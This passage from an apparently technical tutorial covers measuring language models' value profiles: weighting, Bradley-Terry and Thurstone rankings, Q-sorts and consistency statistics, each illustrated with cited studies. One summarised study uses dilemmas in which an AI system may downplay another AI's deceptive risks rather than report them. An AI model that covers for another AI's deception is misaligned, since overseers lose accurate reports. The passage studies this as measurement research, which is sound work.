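| GPT-4 | 0.714 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.280 | 0.021 | 0.699 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.000 |

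Qwen-chat-7B's profile comes almost entirely from its answers to the A/B form, and Baichuan-chat-13B's almost entirely from its answers to the Repeat form. Didenko and colleagues remark that the method thus allows different mixes of prompts for different models. If both models chose the individualist option 60% of the time in the A/B form and 40% of the time in the Repeat form, the weights in the table would give Qwen a score of 0.60 and Baichuan 0.40. Qwen would then look individualist and Baichuan collectivist, although they had the same score in each form.

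A second problem is that the raw count of flips grows with the number of runs. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question once per prompt, two other models three times and the rest five times. Suppose that a model's choice flips on 10% of the questions in one form and on 50% in another. With one run, the difference is about 1,180 flips, and the steadier form gets 3.3 times the weight of the other. With five runs, the difference is about 5,900 flips, and the ratio is 367, even though the model is equally stable in both cases. Dividing the count by the number of runs would prevent this.

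Finally, the method assumes that the form that gets the most consistent answers is the most accurate. But a form that pushes a model towards the same option every time would also get a high weight. A model might also change its answer because it has no clear preference between two reasonable options, in which case the inconsistency is part of the result.

Scores computed with different weights are not directly comparable. A researcher can use one common set of weights, or publish a separate score for each form and check whether the models rank in the same order on each. Fitted weights might still be useful for describing a single model if the report also gives the unweighted scores.

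Missing answers can unintentionally create different weights, because a question that a model does not answer has a weight of zero for that model. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict how a person from a given country would answer, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer 96.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79.0%. Their scores for how far the country prompt moved answers towards the real ones were almost equal, at 0.073 and 0.075, but were calculated from different sets of answers. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models answered would base both scores on the same questions, but would leave fewer of them.

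### Sensitivity checks

A simple check is to leave out one item at a time and see how far the score moves. In the worked example, this gives the following ranges:

| Value | All items | Lowest score with one item left out | Highest score with one item left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Benevolence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Self-direction | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

The self-direction score depends on which items the survey includes. The weighted score of 0.625 is no better supported than the original 0.50, though it looks exact.

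Jian and colleagues ran two checks of this kind. Their scores measure how well models imitate people, so the results show how weights affect averages over survey questions rather than how they affect value profiles. The first check replaced equal weight per dimension with equal weight per question and compared the two rankings of the nine models:

| What the ranking measures | Rank correlation between the two weightings |
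|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.933 |
| How evenly accuracy is spread across countries | 0.567 |
| Both combined | 0.750 |

Swapping four pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking of nine gives a correlation of 0.933, while moving a single model six or seven places gives one of about 0.567. The ranking of countries by how accurately models imitate their people was also stable, with a correlation of 0.935.

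The second check left out one dimension at a time. Country rankings hardly changed, with average correlations between 0.939 and 0.983 depending on the model. The measure of evenness was again less stable. For the most sensitive model, it varied by 0.0298 depending on the omitted dimension, more than the 0.0260 gap between the most and least even models in the main results.

Jian and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on the weights. This is true of average accuracy and the overall pattern across countries, but their ranking of models by evenness clearly does depend on the weights.

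Song and colleagues tested how weighting affects the actual value profiles of eight models. They computed each model's ten-value profile as a macro-average and as a micro-average, and ranked the values both ways. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.92 and ranged from 0.79 for GPT-OSS-120B to 1.00 for Qwen2.5-7B. With ten values, moving one value three places and shifting each value it passes by one gives a correlation of roughly 0.92. The two rankings agree closely, but the difference could still change which values make the top three.

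The choice of average mattered more in the comparison between these profiles and the models' questionnaire answers. It shifted the correlation between the two kinds of profile by up to 0.31 for individual models, but agreement remained weak overall.

Reply length was a less visible weight in the same study, but it had a larger effect. The researchers scored each reply by its total log probability, which is the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) multiplied by the number of tokens, so long replies had more influence than short ones. When they used the average instead, the mean correlation with the PVQ-40 profiles fell from 0.31 to −0.04.

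## Rankings built from choices between values

Averages and majority rules score each value separately, although real decisions often favour one value at the expense of another. Some researchers build this conflict into the survey by setting two values against each other in each item and labelling which one wins. In an invented example, "Should parents let their sixteen-year-old travel abroad alone?", a "yes" counts as a win for self-direction over security.

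### Why counting wins misleads

Suppose that a model's answers to 52 such items give these results:

| Contest | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence against security | 12 | Benevolence wins 8, security wins 4 |
| Security against power | 40 | Security wins 36, power wins 4 |

Security wins 40 of its 52 contests (77%), while benevolence wins 8 of 12 (67%). Ranking the values by their share of wins would put security first, even though benevolence wins two thirds of the contests between them. Security's share is higher because 40 of its 52 contests are easy ones against power.

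This problem disappears if the survey compares every pair of values equally often. With hundreds or thousands of values, that would take far too many items, so researchers need a method that adjusts for the strength of the values each one is compared with.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each value $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that the result of a contest depends only on the difference between two strengths:

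$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Two values of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A value that is stronger by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that is stronger by 3 has a 95% chance.

The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. In the example, benevolence beats security with odds of 8 to 4, so the gap is ln 2, or 0.69. Security beats power with odds of 36 to 4, a gap of ln 9, or 2.20. Only the gaps affect the odds, so researchers usually set the average strength to zero. The strengths are then 1.19 for benevolence, 0.50 for security and −1.70 for power, which puts benevolence first. The model also predicts that benevolence would beat power about 95% of the time, although no item compared them. This prediction assumes that the two gaps add up.

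When values meet in many combinations, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. It maximises

$$\sum_{\text{contests}} \log P(\text{winner beats loser}).$$

At the maximum, the predicted number of wins for each value equals its actual number. The program can start with equal strengths, raise the strength of each value that won more often than predicted, lower the others, and repeat. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data analysts by users' choices, lists several iterative algorithms for this task.

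A value that was chosen in every comparison would get an infinite strength, because a larger gap between it and the other values would always fit the data better. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading web documents, prevents this with a small penalty on large strengths. The comparisons must also connect all the values, because if one group is never compared with the rest, the data cannot show which is stronger.

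Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve on a different scale. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. The traditional Elo method updates ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games. Fitting the ratings to all the games at once removes the effect of order.

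Thurstone's model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, starts from a different idea. The appeal of each option varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the option with more appeal at the moment of choice wins. If the variation follows a normal distribution,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

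where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal standard deviations, the predictions are almost the same as Bradley-Terry's. Separate standard deviations allow for a model that is steady about some options and erratic about others.

### A ranking of 3,302 values

The Alignment Forum post *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, by a researcher named Tim, applies the Bradley-Terry model to 43,960 chat questions. The data come from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a search for contradictions and gaps in model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's models should behave.

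Zhang, Sleight and colleagues started from a list of over 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had language models write a user request that brought the two values into conflict. They also created versions of each request whose wording favoured one of the two values. Twelve models answered the resulting 410,000 requests, and an automated grader scored every answer from 0 (extremely opposed to a value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it).

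The 43,960 questions are a subset on which the twelve models disagreed strongly, with similar questions removed. This selection is useful for finding unclear specifications, but it probably makes the models look more different than they would in ordinary use. The original paper compared the models by counting how often each expressed values from 26 broad categories. For example, Claude models expressed "ethical responsibility" more often, and OpenAI's models "efficiency and resource optimization". These counts compare models with one another, whereas Tim wanted to rank the values within each model.

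He treated each question as a contest between its two values. In one case, a user asked how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. The answer scored 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so legal justice won, although 2 is on the opposing side of the scale. A win shows only that an answer favoured one value more than the other, or opposed it less, so the ranking doesn't show how strongly the model endorses each value.

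The questions cover less than 1% of the roughly 5.4 million possible pairs of values, and each value appears in only about 27 questions on average.

#### The correction for wording

The fit includes an extra term for questions whose wording favours one value. A natural way to write this is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j + b\,d)}},$$

where $d$ is +1 if the wording favours $i$, −1 if it favours $j$ and 0 if it is neutral. The program estimates the size of the effect, $b$, together with the strengths. *DSArena* uses added terms in a similar way to correct for users' preference for an answer in a particular position.

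Two models' strengths for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" show what the numbers mean:

| | GPT-4.1-mini | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of dramatic craft | 1.71 | 3.69 |
| Strength of narrative restraint | −0.02 | −3.41 |
| Gap | 1.73 | 7.10 |
| Chance that dramatic craft wins, before the correction | 85% | 99.9% |
| The same gap in Elo points | 301 | 1,233 |

If $b$ were 1, a question worded in favour of restraint would lower the chance for GPT-4.1-mini from 85% to 67%, but for Grok-4 only from 99.9% to 99.8%. The 99.9% is an extrapolation, because it implies odds of about 1,200 to 1, and a few dozen contests per value are too few to confirm that directly.

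### Testing whether one ranking fits

The Bradley-Terry model produces a ranking from any set of connected contests, even if every winner was picked at random. It also has thousands of adjustable strengths, so it can fit chance patterns in the data. Held-out accuracy is a fairer test because it measures how well the ranking predicts contests left out of the fitting. Tim fitted the strengths to a random 90% of the questions, predicted the winners in the other 10%, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

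| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. A single ranking therefore accounts for most of Grok-4's choices but predicts o4-mini's only modestly better than chance.

A low score may mean that the model's preferences are weak. If the stronger value in every pair wins only 62% of the time, even the correct ranking will predict only 62% of choices. The preferences may also change with the situation or form a majority cycle, such as three values that each win two thirds of the contests against the next. All three values in that cycle win equally often, so Bradley-Terry gives them equal strengths and predicts 50% for each pair, as if the model had no preferences. A separate prediction for each pair would be right 67% of the time.

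Comparing these two kinds of prediction would help separate weak preferences from preferences that do not fit a ranking. It would require asking about the same pairs many times, which is practical for 16 values but not for 3,302.

High accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because some contests are easy to predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking has "ethical negligence" and "manipulation" near the bottom. Correctly predicting that they will lose to almost anything else does not show that the ranking has honesty and kindness in the right order.

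Tim also tested the rankings on longer conversations, using Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which an AI agent talks to the model under test. An automated grader then scored how much the model embodied each value. The test covered four models and twenty pairs of values, with four conversations per pair. The rankings predicted the preferred value better than chance, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini, whose gaps were smaller. They also predicted which of two models would favour a value more strongly, but only for some pairs of models. Because the value pairs were chosen for their large predicted gaps, the test provides little evidence about values that are close together in the ranking.

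Several rankings may describe a model better than one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) combines several Bradley-Terry rankings and assumes that the model decides some choices by a coin flip. With a coin-flip rate of $\alpha$, the chance of winning for a single ranking becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, even the strongest value wins at most 90% of the time. A mixture can also show structure that a single ranking misses. If a model follows one order in half its runs and the reverse in the other half, each value wins half of its comparisons with any other, so a single Bradley-Terry ranking would make the model look indifferent.

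### Several values behind each action

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks only 16 values, derived from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Its method, LitmusValues, uses 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values that support each action. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other, and each value's Elo rating is calculated from these wins and losses.

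In one dilemma, an AI system monitors another that may be deceiving people but also provides healthcare to vulnerable patients. Downplaying the risks is labeled with care and protection, and reporting them accurately is labeled with protection, professionalism and truthfulness. If each value on one side competes with each value on the other, one decision produces six contests, including protection against itself. Choosing to report accurately would then count as protection beating care but losing to professionalism and truthfulness.

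These contests are not independent, and the decision does not show which of the three values determined it. A value that often appears beside truthfulness could rank higher just because truthfulness wins. Human annotators checked 150 dilemmas and mostly agreed that the listed values supported the actions, with a mean rating of 4.25 out of 5, but their ratings do not show which value mattered most.

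Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models. The models differed more on care, which was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Chiu and colleagues also calculated separate ratings for when a value affected humans and when it affected other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when humans were affected, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when AI systems were. These are large shifts in a ranking of only 16 places, and an overall ranking doesn't show them.

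*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and others about choices that depend on context the fit leaves out. If all pairs are equally likely to be drawn, Bradley-Terry ranks the options by their average chance of winning, known as the Borda count. A value that wins narrowly in most situations can therefore outrank one that matters enormously in a few.

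### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) rank outcomes rather than named values. Their 500 outcomes include "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, usually ten times per prompt, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which to ask about. It began with a random selection, fitted a first ranking, and then favoured pairs whose outcomes were close together in that ranking and had appeared in few comparisons. An outcome's share of wins would be especially misleading here, because highly ranked outcomes are mostly compared with each other.

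Larger models had higher held-out accuracy and fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems, but the results support coherence only within this question format.

They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. GPT-4o picked option A in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They therefore read "always A" as a sign of indifference, which averaging turns into a 50–50 preference. Averaging also improved held-out accuracy across many models.

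#### Exchange rates between lives

The study's best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country $X$,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

and calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. The logarithm can turn a mild preference into a dramatic ratio. Suppose that $a$ is 0.2 for both countries and that every outcome has a standard deviation of 1. A ten-to-one exchange rate then requires a utility gap of only 0.46 at equal numbers, which means choosing the Japanese lives 63% of the time.

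In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned whether GPT-4o has such a preference. They asked it to compare lives in the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair, so all eleven countries scored 0.50.

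Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias may come from the design of the evaluation. However, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, argues that forced choices reveal leanings that evasive answers otherwise obscure. Models could have been trained to give the neutral answers, and the forced ones could still matter in a task with no neutral option. But a forced choice alone doesn't show whether a model has a serious preference or is only breaking a tie.

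Allowing ties would preserve this distinction. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares models rather than values, uses an extension of Bradley-Terry that gives ties their own probability. This extension would represent GPT-4o's neutral answers as equal strengths and a very strong tendency to tie.

Later studies have reused the method of Mazeika and colleagues. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) avoided selective sampling by asking about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 rankings, one for each combination of model and subject area, and each predicted held-out choices with more than 85% accuracy. This accuracy does not establish whether the rankings also predict behaviour.

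Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used a stricter test that asks for amounts of money. If a model estimates that a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. The judgments concern other people's preferences, not the model's own, but they show that a model may rank options consistently without being consistent about how far apart they are.

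### Sorting many statements at once

In a Q-sort, the respondent sorts many statements in one task by placing them in columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column has a fixed number of places, so the respondent must prioritize some statements over others. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 35 people and 12 language models 140 moral statements, each tied to one of Schwartz's 19 refined values.

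| Column score | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

People placed the statements directly, but the models ranked all 140, and a program assigned the top eight to +4, the next twelve to +3, and so on. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, which produced 240 sorts in total.

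A complete ranking determines all 9,730 pairwise comparisons between the statements and cannot contain a cycle. The format guarantees this consistency, so it is not evidence that separate choices would be consistent. The fixed columns also remove differences in overall endorsement, as centring does. Someone who agrees with every statement must still put eight in the lowest column.

The consistency of rankings across repeated runs varied greatly between models. At temperature zero, the average rank correlation between runs was 1.00 for Qwen3-32B and 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.48 for GPT-5.1.

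Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. The correlation between GPT-5.1's average priorities under different phrasings was just 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. The researchers ran each phrasing only three times, so some of the difference may be random variation between runs.

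## Measuring the consistency that a profile leaves out

A value's rank, share or average does not show how much the answers behind it varied. In the worked example, benevolence scores 0.80 and self-direction 0.50, but the answers on self-direction vary less from run to run. A researcher who has kept the individual answers can measure this variation and publish it with the profile.

### Variation between items and between runs

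Count each supporting answer as 1 and each opposing answer as 0. Let $p_i$ be the share of runs of item $i$ that support its value, and $\bar{p}$ the mean of these shares over the value's $k$ items. If every item has the same number of runs, the variance of the answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{between runs}}.$$

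| Value | Share | Variance between items | Variance between runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.64 | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.230 |
| Benevolence | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Self-direction | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Publishing the total would add nothing because it depends only on the share, but the split is new information. Self-direction's middling score comes from two firm, opposite answers, while benevolence's score comes from small variations around one position. Security has both kinds of variation.

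The split also suggests a different next step for each value. More runs would give a better estimate of how often the model opposes benevolence, but they would not help with self-direction. For that value, the researcher should reread Dir-1 and Dir-2 to see how they differ, starting with the label of Dir-2, which two of the five annotators doubted.

With so few answers, the figures are rough. Some of security's variance between items is noise from the runs, because five runs cannot measure an item's true rate of support precisely. Benevolence's zero variance between items is partly luck. Even if the true rate were 80% on every item, all three would show exactly four supporting runs only about 7% of the time.

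### Measures to publish with a profile

Several standard measures can accompany a profile, and each is blind to some kinds of disagreement.

| Measure | What it compares | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | Runs of one item | Answers that vary between runs | Firm but opposite answers to different items |
| Agreement between runs | Runs of one item | Answers that vary between runs | The same |
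| Variance between items | Items on one value | Support on some items and opposition on others | Variation between runs that is the same on every item |
| Cronbach's alpha | Items, across many respondents | Items that do not rise and fall together | A habit of agreeing with everything |
| Kendall's W | Rankings of models under different conditions | Changes in the order of the models | Shifts that affect all models equally |

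#### Entropy and agreement between runs

Entropy measures how evenly the runs spread over the possible answers. If $p_{ia}$ is the share of runs of item $i$ that give answer $a$, the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_a p_{ia}\log_2 p_{ia}.$$

With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 bits for a unanimous item to 1 bit for an even split. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The researcher should calculate entropy for each item and then average the results. Self-direction's average entropy is 0, but pooling its ten answers first would give 1 bit. Zhang and colleagues used entropy to compare repeated answers, and it was near zero for mathematics questions but varied widely for emoji choices.

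Agreement between runs is the chance that two randomly chosen runs of an item give the same answer. In the worked example, it averages 0.68 for security, 0.60 for benevolence and 1.00 for self-direction.

A cruder version is the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes at least once. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters every item ten times. On the PVQ-40, the flip rate ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B to 100% for GLM4-9B. But on 1,613 dilemmas with two options each, GLM4-9B's flip rate was 0%, so flip rates are hard to compare across formats. The flip rate also grows with the number of runs, as union does. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has a 40% chance of changing it at least once in ten runs.

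A model can give the same answer in every run and still change it when the prompt changes slightly. Du and colleagues made minor changes to the PVQ-40 prompts, and Mistral-7B again answered each altered prompt the same way in all ten runs. But these answers matched its original ones only 21% of the time, little better than picking one of the six options at random. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the same model with the same prompt.

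#### Cronbach's alpha and the habit of agreeing

Psychologists usually check a questionnaire's internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of $k$ items, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the items rise and fall together, the totals vary much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1.

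Alpha needs many respondents, such as a panel of models or one model playing many people, so it cannot be calculated from the worked example's table. It also rises with the number of items in the scale. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the Spearman–Brown formula for this effect in tests of people working with AI. If items have an average correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for three items and 0.81 for ten. A PVQ value with three portraits therefore tends to have a low alpha even if the portraits all measure the same value.

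Language models can do well on this measure. *MindShift* (2025) gave them the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, and most had alphas of around 0.8, similar to those of people. The inventory's built-in checks for inconsistent answering still marked some models' results as untrustworthy.

A high alpha may also have nothing to do with the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

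$$x_{ij} = c + k_j(\theta_i - c) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $c$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is a bias towards high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. If a scale has no reversed items, the two respondents look equally anxious, and both anxiety and the tendency to agree raise alpha.

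Reversed items help separate a model's position on a trait from its bias towards agreement. Suppose a model averages 4.5 on the normal items and 4.1 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its position on the trait is only 0.2 from the midpoint, which is half the difference between the two averages. Its bias towards agreement is 1.3, because its average over both kinds of item is 4.3 and the midpoint is 3.

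Meyer and colleagues gave a balanced personality inventory to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. People who scored high on the normal items tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits, but for the models the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The bias was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear. Didenko and colleagues summarise the study's results for 29 scales and tasks, and report that alpha was 0.85–0.96 where all items pointed the same way and zero or below on balanced scales.

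The study covered personality and risk attitudes, not values. But all PVQ portraits are keyed in the same direction, so a high alpha on the PVQ would face the same objection. Centring removes a bias that is equal on all items, so the centred profile is safer than the raw alpha.

### Why errors belong to items

Standard errors should come from the item means, because all runs of an item share its wording, its topic and any mistake in its label.

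For security, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36/25} = 0.096$ if we treat the 25 answers as independent, and 0.16 if we calculate it from the five item shares. For self-direction, the two errors are 0.16 and 0.50, so we can infer almost nothing from these answers about how the model would answer other self-direction items. For benevolence, the item-based error is zero, but three items are too few to estimate an error reliably.

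The same reasoning shows where to spend a limited number of queries. With $k$ items and $n$ runs of each, the variance of a value's share is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{kn}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. After the usual corrections for small samples, the security answers give estimates of 0.096 for $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ and 0.160 for $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$, which lead to these standard errors:

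| Items | Runs per item | Total answers | Standard error for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.113 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.101 |

Asking 25 items once each is better than asking five items a hundred times each. But with only one run per item, you can't separate the two kinds of variance, so a few repeats are still worthwhile.

Generalisability theory extends this approach to other sources of variation, such as prompts and raters. Didenko and colleagues cite Žatuchin's calculation that going from one repeat to twenty raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Their own data are an extreme case, because they collected nearly all of their 6,338 to 11,200 answers per model at temperature zero, which made repeated answers almost identical. The median effective number of independent answers was 227, close to the number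 of scenarios in the survey.

Treating answers to the same scenario as independent can change a study's conclusions. Didenko and colleagues tested whether switching from English to Russian changed the scores of eleven models on two axes, which makes 22 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, eleven differences were significant when they treated every answer as independent, but none were when they used one figure per scenario.

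### Relations between answers

Averages also do not show how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a population wants religion to have a larger role in society, and half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. The same people may hold both opinions, or the two opinions may be unrelated. Both averages are 50% either way, but the correlation is 1 in the first case and could be 0 in the second.

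Libovický introduced a measure of this consistency, the self-correlation distance. He gave a model all 143 World Values Survey prompts in one conversation, repeated the conversation many times and treated each one as a respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, first across conversations and then across human respondents, and combined the differences between the two sets of correlations into one number. To interpret this number, he compared it with the distances between human populations, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

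When Mistral reasoned before answering, its average answers were close to those of Americans. The mean squared difference was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from the American data was 1.62, much larger than the distance between any two of the human populations. LLaMA 3 matched the averages less well, with a mean squared difference of 0.059, but its self-correlation distance was smaller, at 1.29.

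Mistral's correlations were also stronger overall than people's, which Libovický reads as a sign of overly rigid patterns. Asking the questions in a single conversation may contribute to this, because the model can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. The four models he tested were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the example shows that a model can closely match a population's averages without being a good stand-in for that population.

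In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern in Schwartz's circle, where neighbouring values rise and fall together. They gave six models the 57-item PVQ, with all the items in a single conversation, 300 times for each of five prompts.

The pattern did not appear with the plain instructions. The answers hardly varied between conversations, and items on the same value often got inconsistent ratings. Out of 19 values, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first (people rank it 16th) and caring for people close to oneself 18th (people rank it first).

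In the "Value Anchor" prompt, the researchers added one sentence telling the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution", and they varied the value between conversations. They mapped the 19 values, placing strongly correlated ones close together, and compared the result with a map based on 53,472 people. The two maps correlated at 0.87–0.95. For GPT-4 at temperature zero, adding the sentence reduced the squared distance between the maps from 0.92 to 0.23.

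The anchor works because a model told to emphasise one value also gives its neighbours high ratings and gives lower ratings to values further round the circle. The models had therefore picked up how human values are related. But the researchers created the differences between respondents by changing the anchor, so the result does not show that a model's ordinary answers have this structure.

Models matched the human ranking of values more easily than the human correlations between values. Many combinations of model and prompt produced rankings that correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking, even where the map of correlations between values was poor. A human-like ranking is therefore weak evidence of a human-like value system.

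### An early finding of consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that models are fairly consistent. They had GPT-4 write over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

Their measure uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The score is the average distance between a model's answers and the distribution closest to all of them. Complete reversals between "supports" and "opposes" give a score of about 0.46.

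Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so. Across related questions on American topics, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for people. Llama 3's inconsistency varied widely by topic and was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal.

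The base version of Llama 3, before training as a chat assistant, had an inconsistency score of only 0.12 and was similarly consistent on all topics. But a model can score low without having firm opinions. One that gives each answer a 50% chance on every question is perfectly consistent. The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the models' answers were probabilities and the people's were all-or-nothing. A model that moves from 60% support to 40% gets a much lower score than a person who changes from yes to no.

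*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reading a model's answer to World Values Survey questions: the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and sampled text. Each method's results changed substantially when the researchers varied the prompt style or the order and labels of the options.

Two studies also disagree about Llama 3 8B. Moore and colleagues found that, unlike the other small models they tested, it had no bias towards options in a particular position. Du and colleagues found that it favoured the second option. When they reversed the order of two options, the model kept its original choice of value only 52% of the time. The two studies used different questions, so the bias may appear only with some questions.

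Shen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions as well as majority answers, but a small number of samples can miss rarer answers. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely, an option with an original probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples. Estimating a distribution therefore takes more runs than estimating an average. For LLaMA 3, Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable mean squared difference and several hundred for a stable comparison of distributions.

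### Stable rankings and shifting scores

A score can change a great deal without affecting how models compare. Kendall's W measures whether several conditions, such as different roles or languages, put the models in the same order. With $c$ conditions, $M$ models and no ties, it is

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j - \bar{R})^2}{c^2(M^3 - M)},$$

where $R_j$ is the sum of model $j$'s ranks over all conditions and $\bar{R}$ is the mean of these sums. Suppose that one condition ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, and W is 0.75. Identical rankings give 1, and random rankings give $1/c$ on average, so a W of 0.5 means nothing for two conditions but something for seven.

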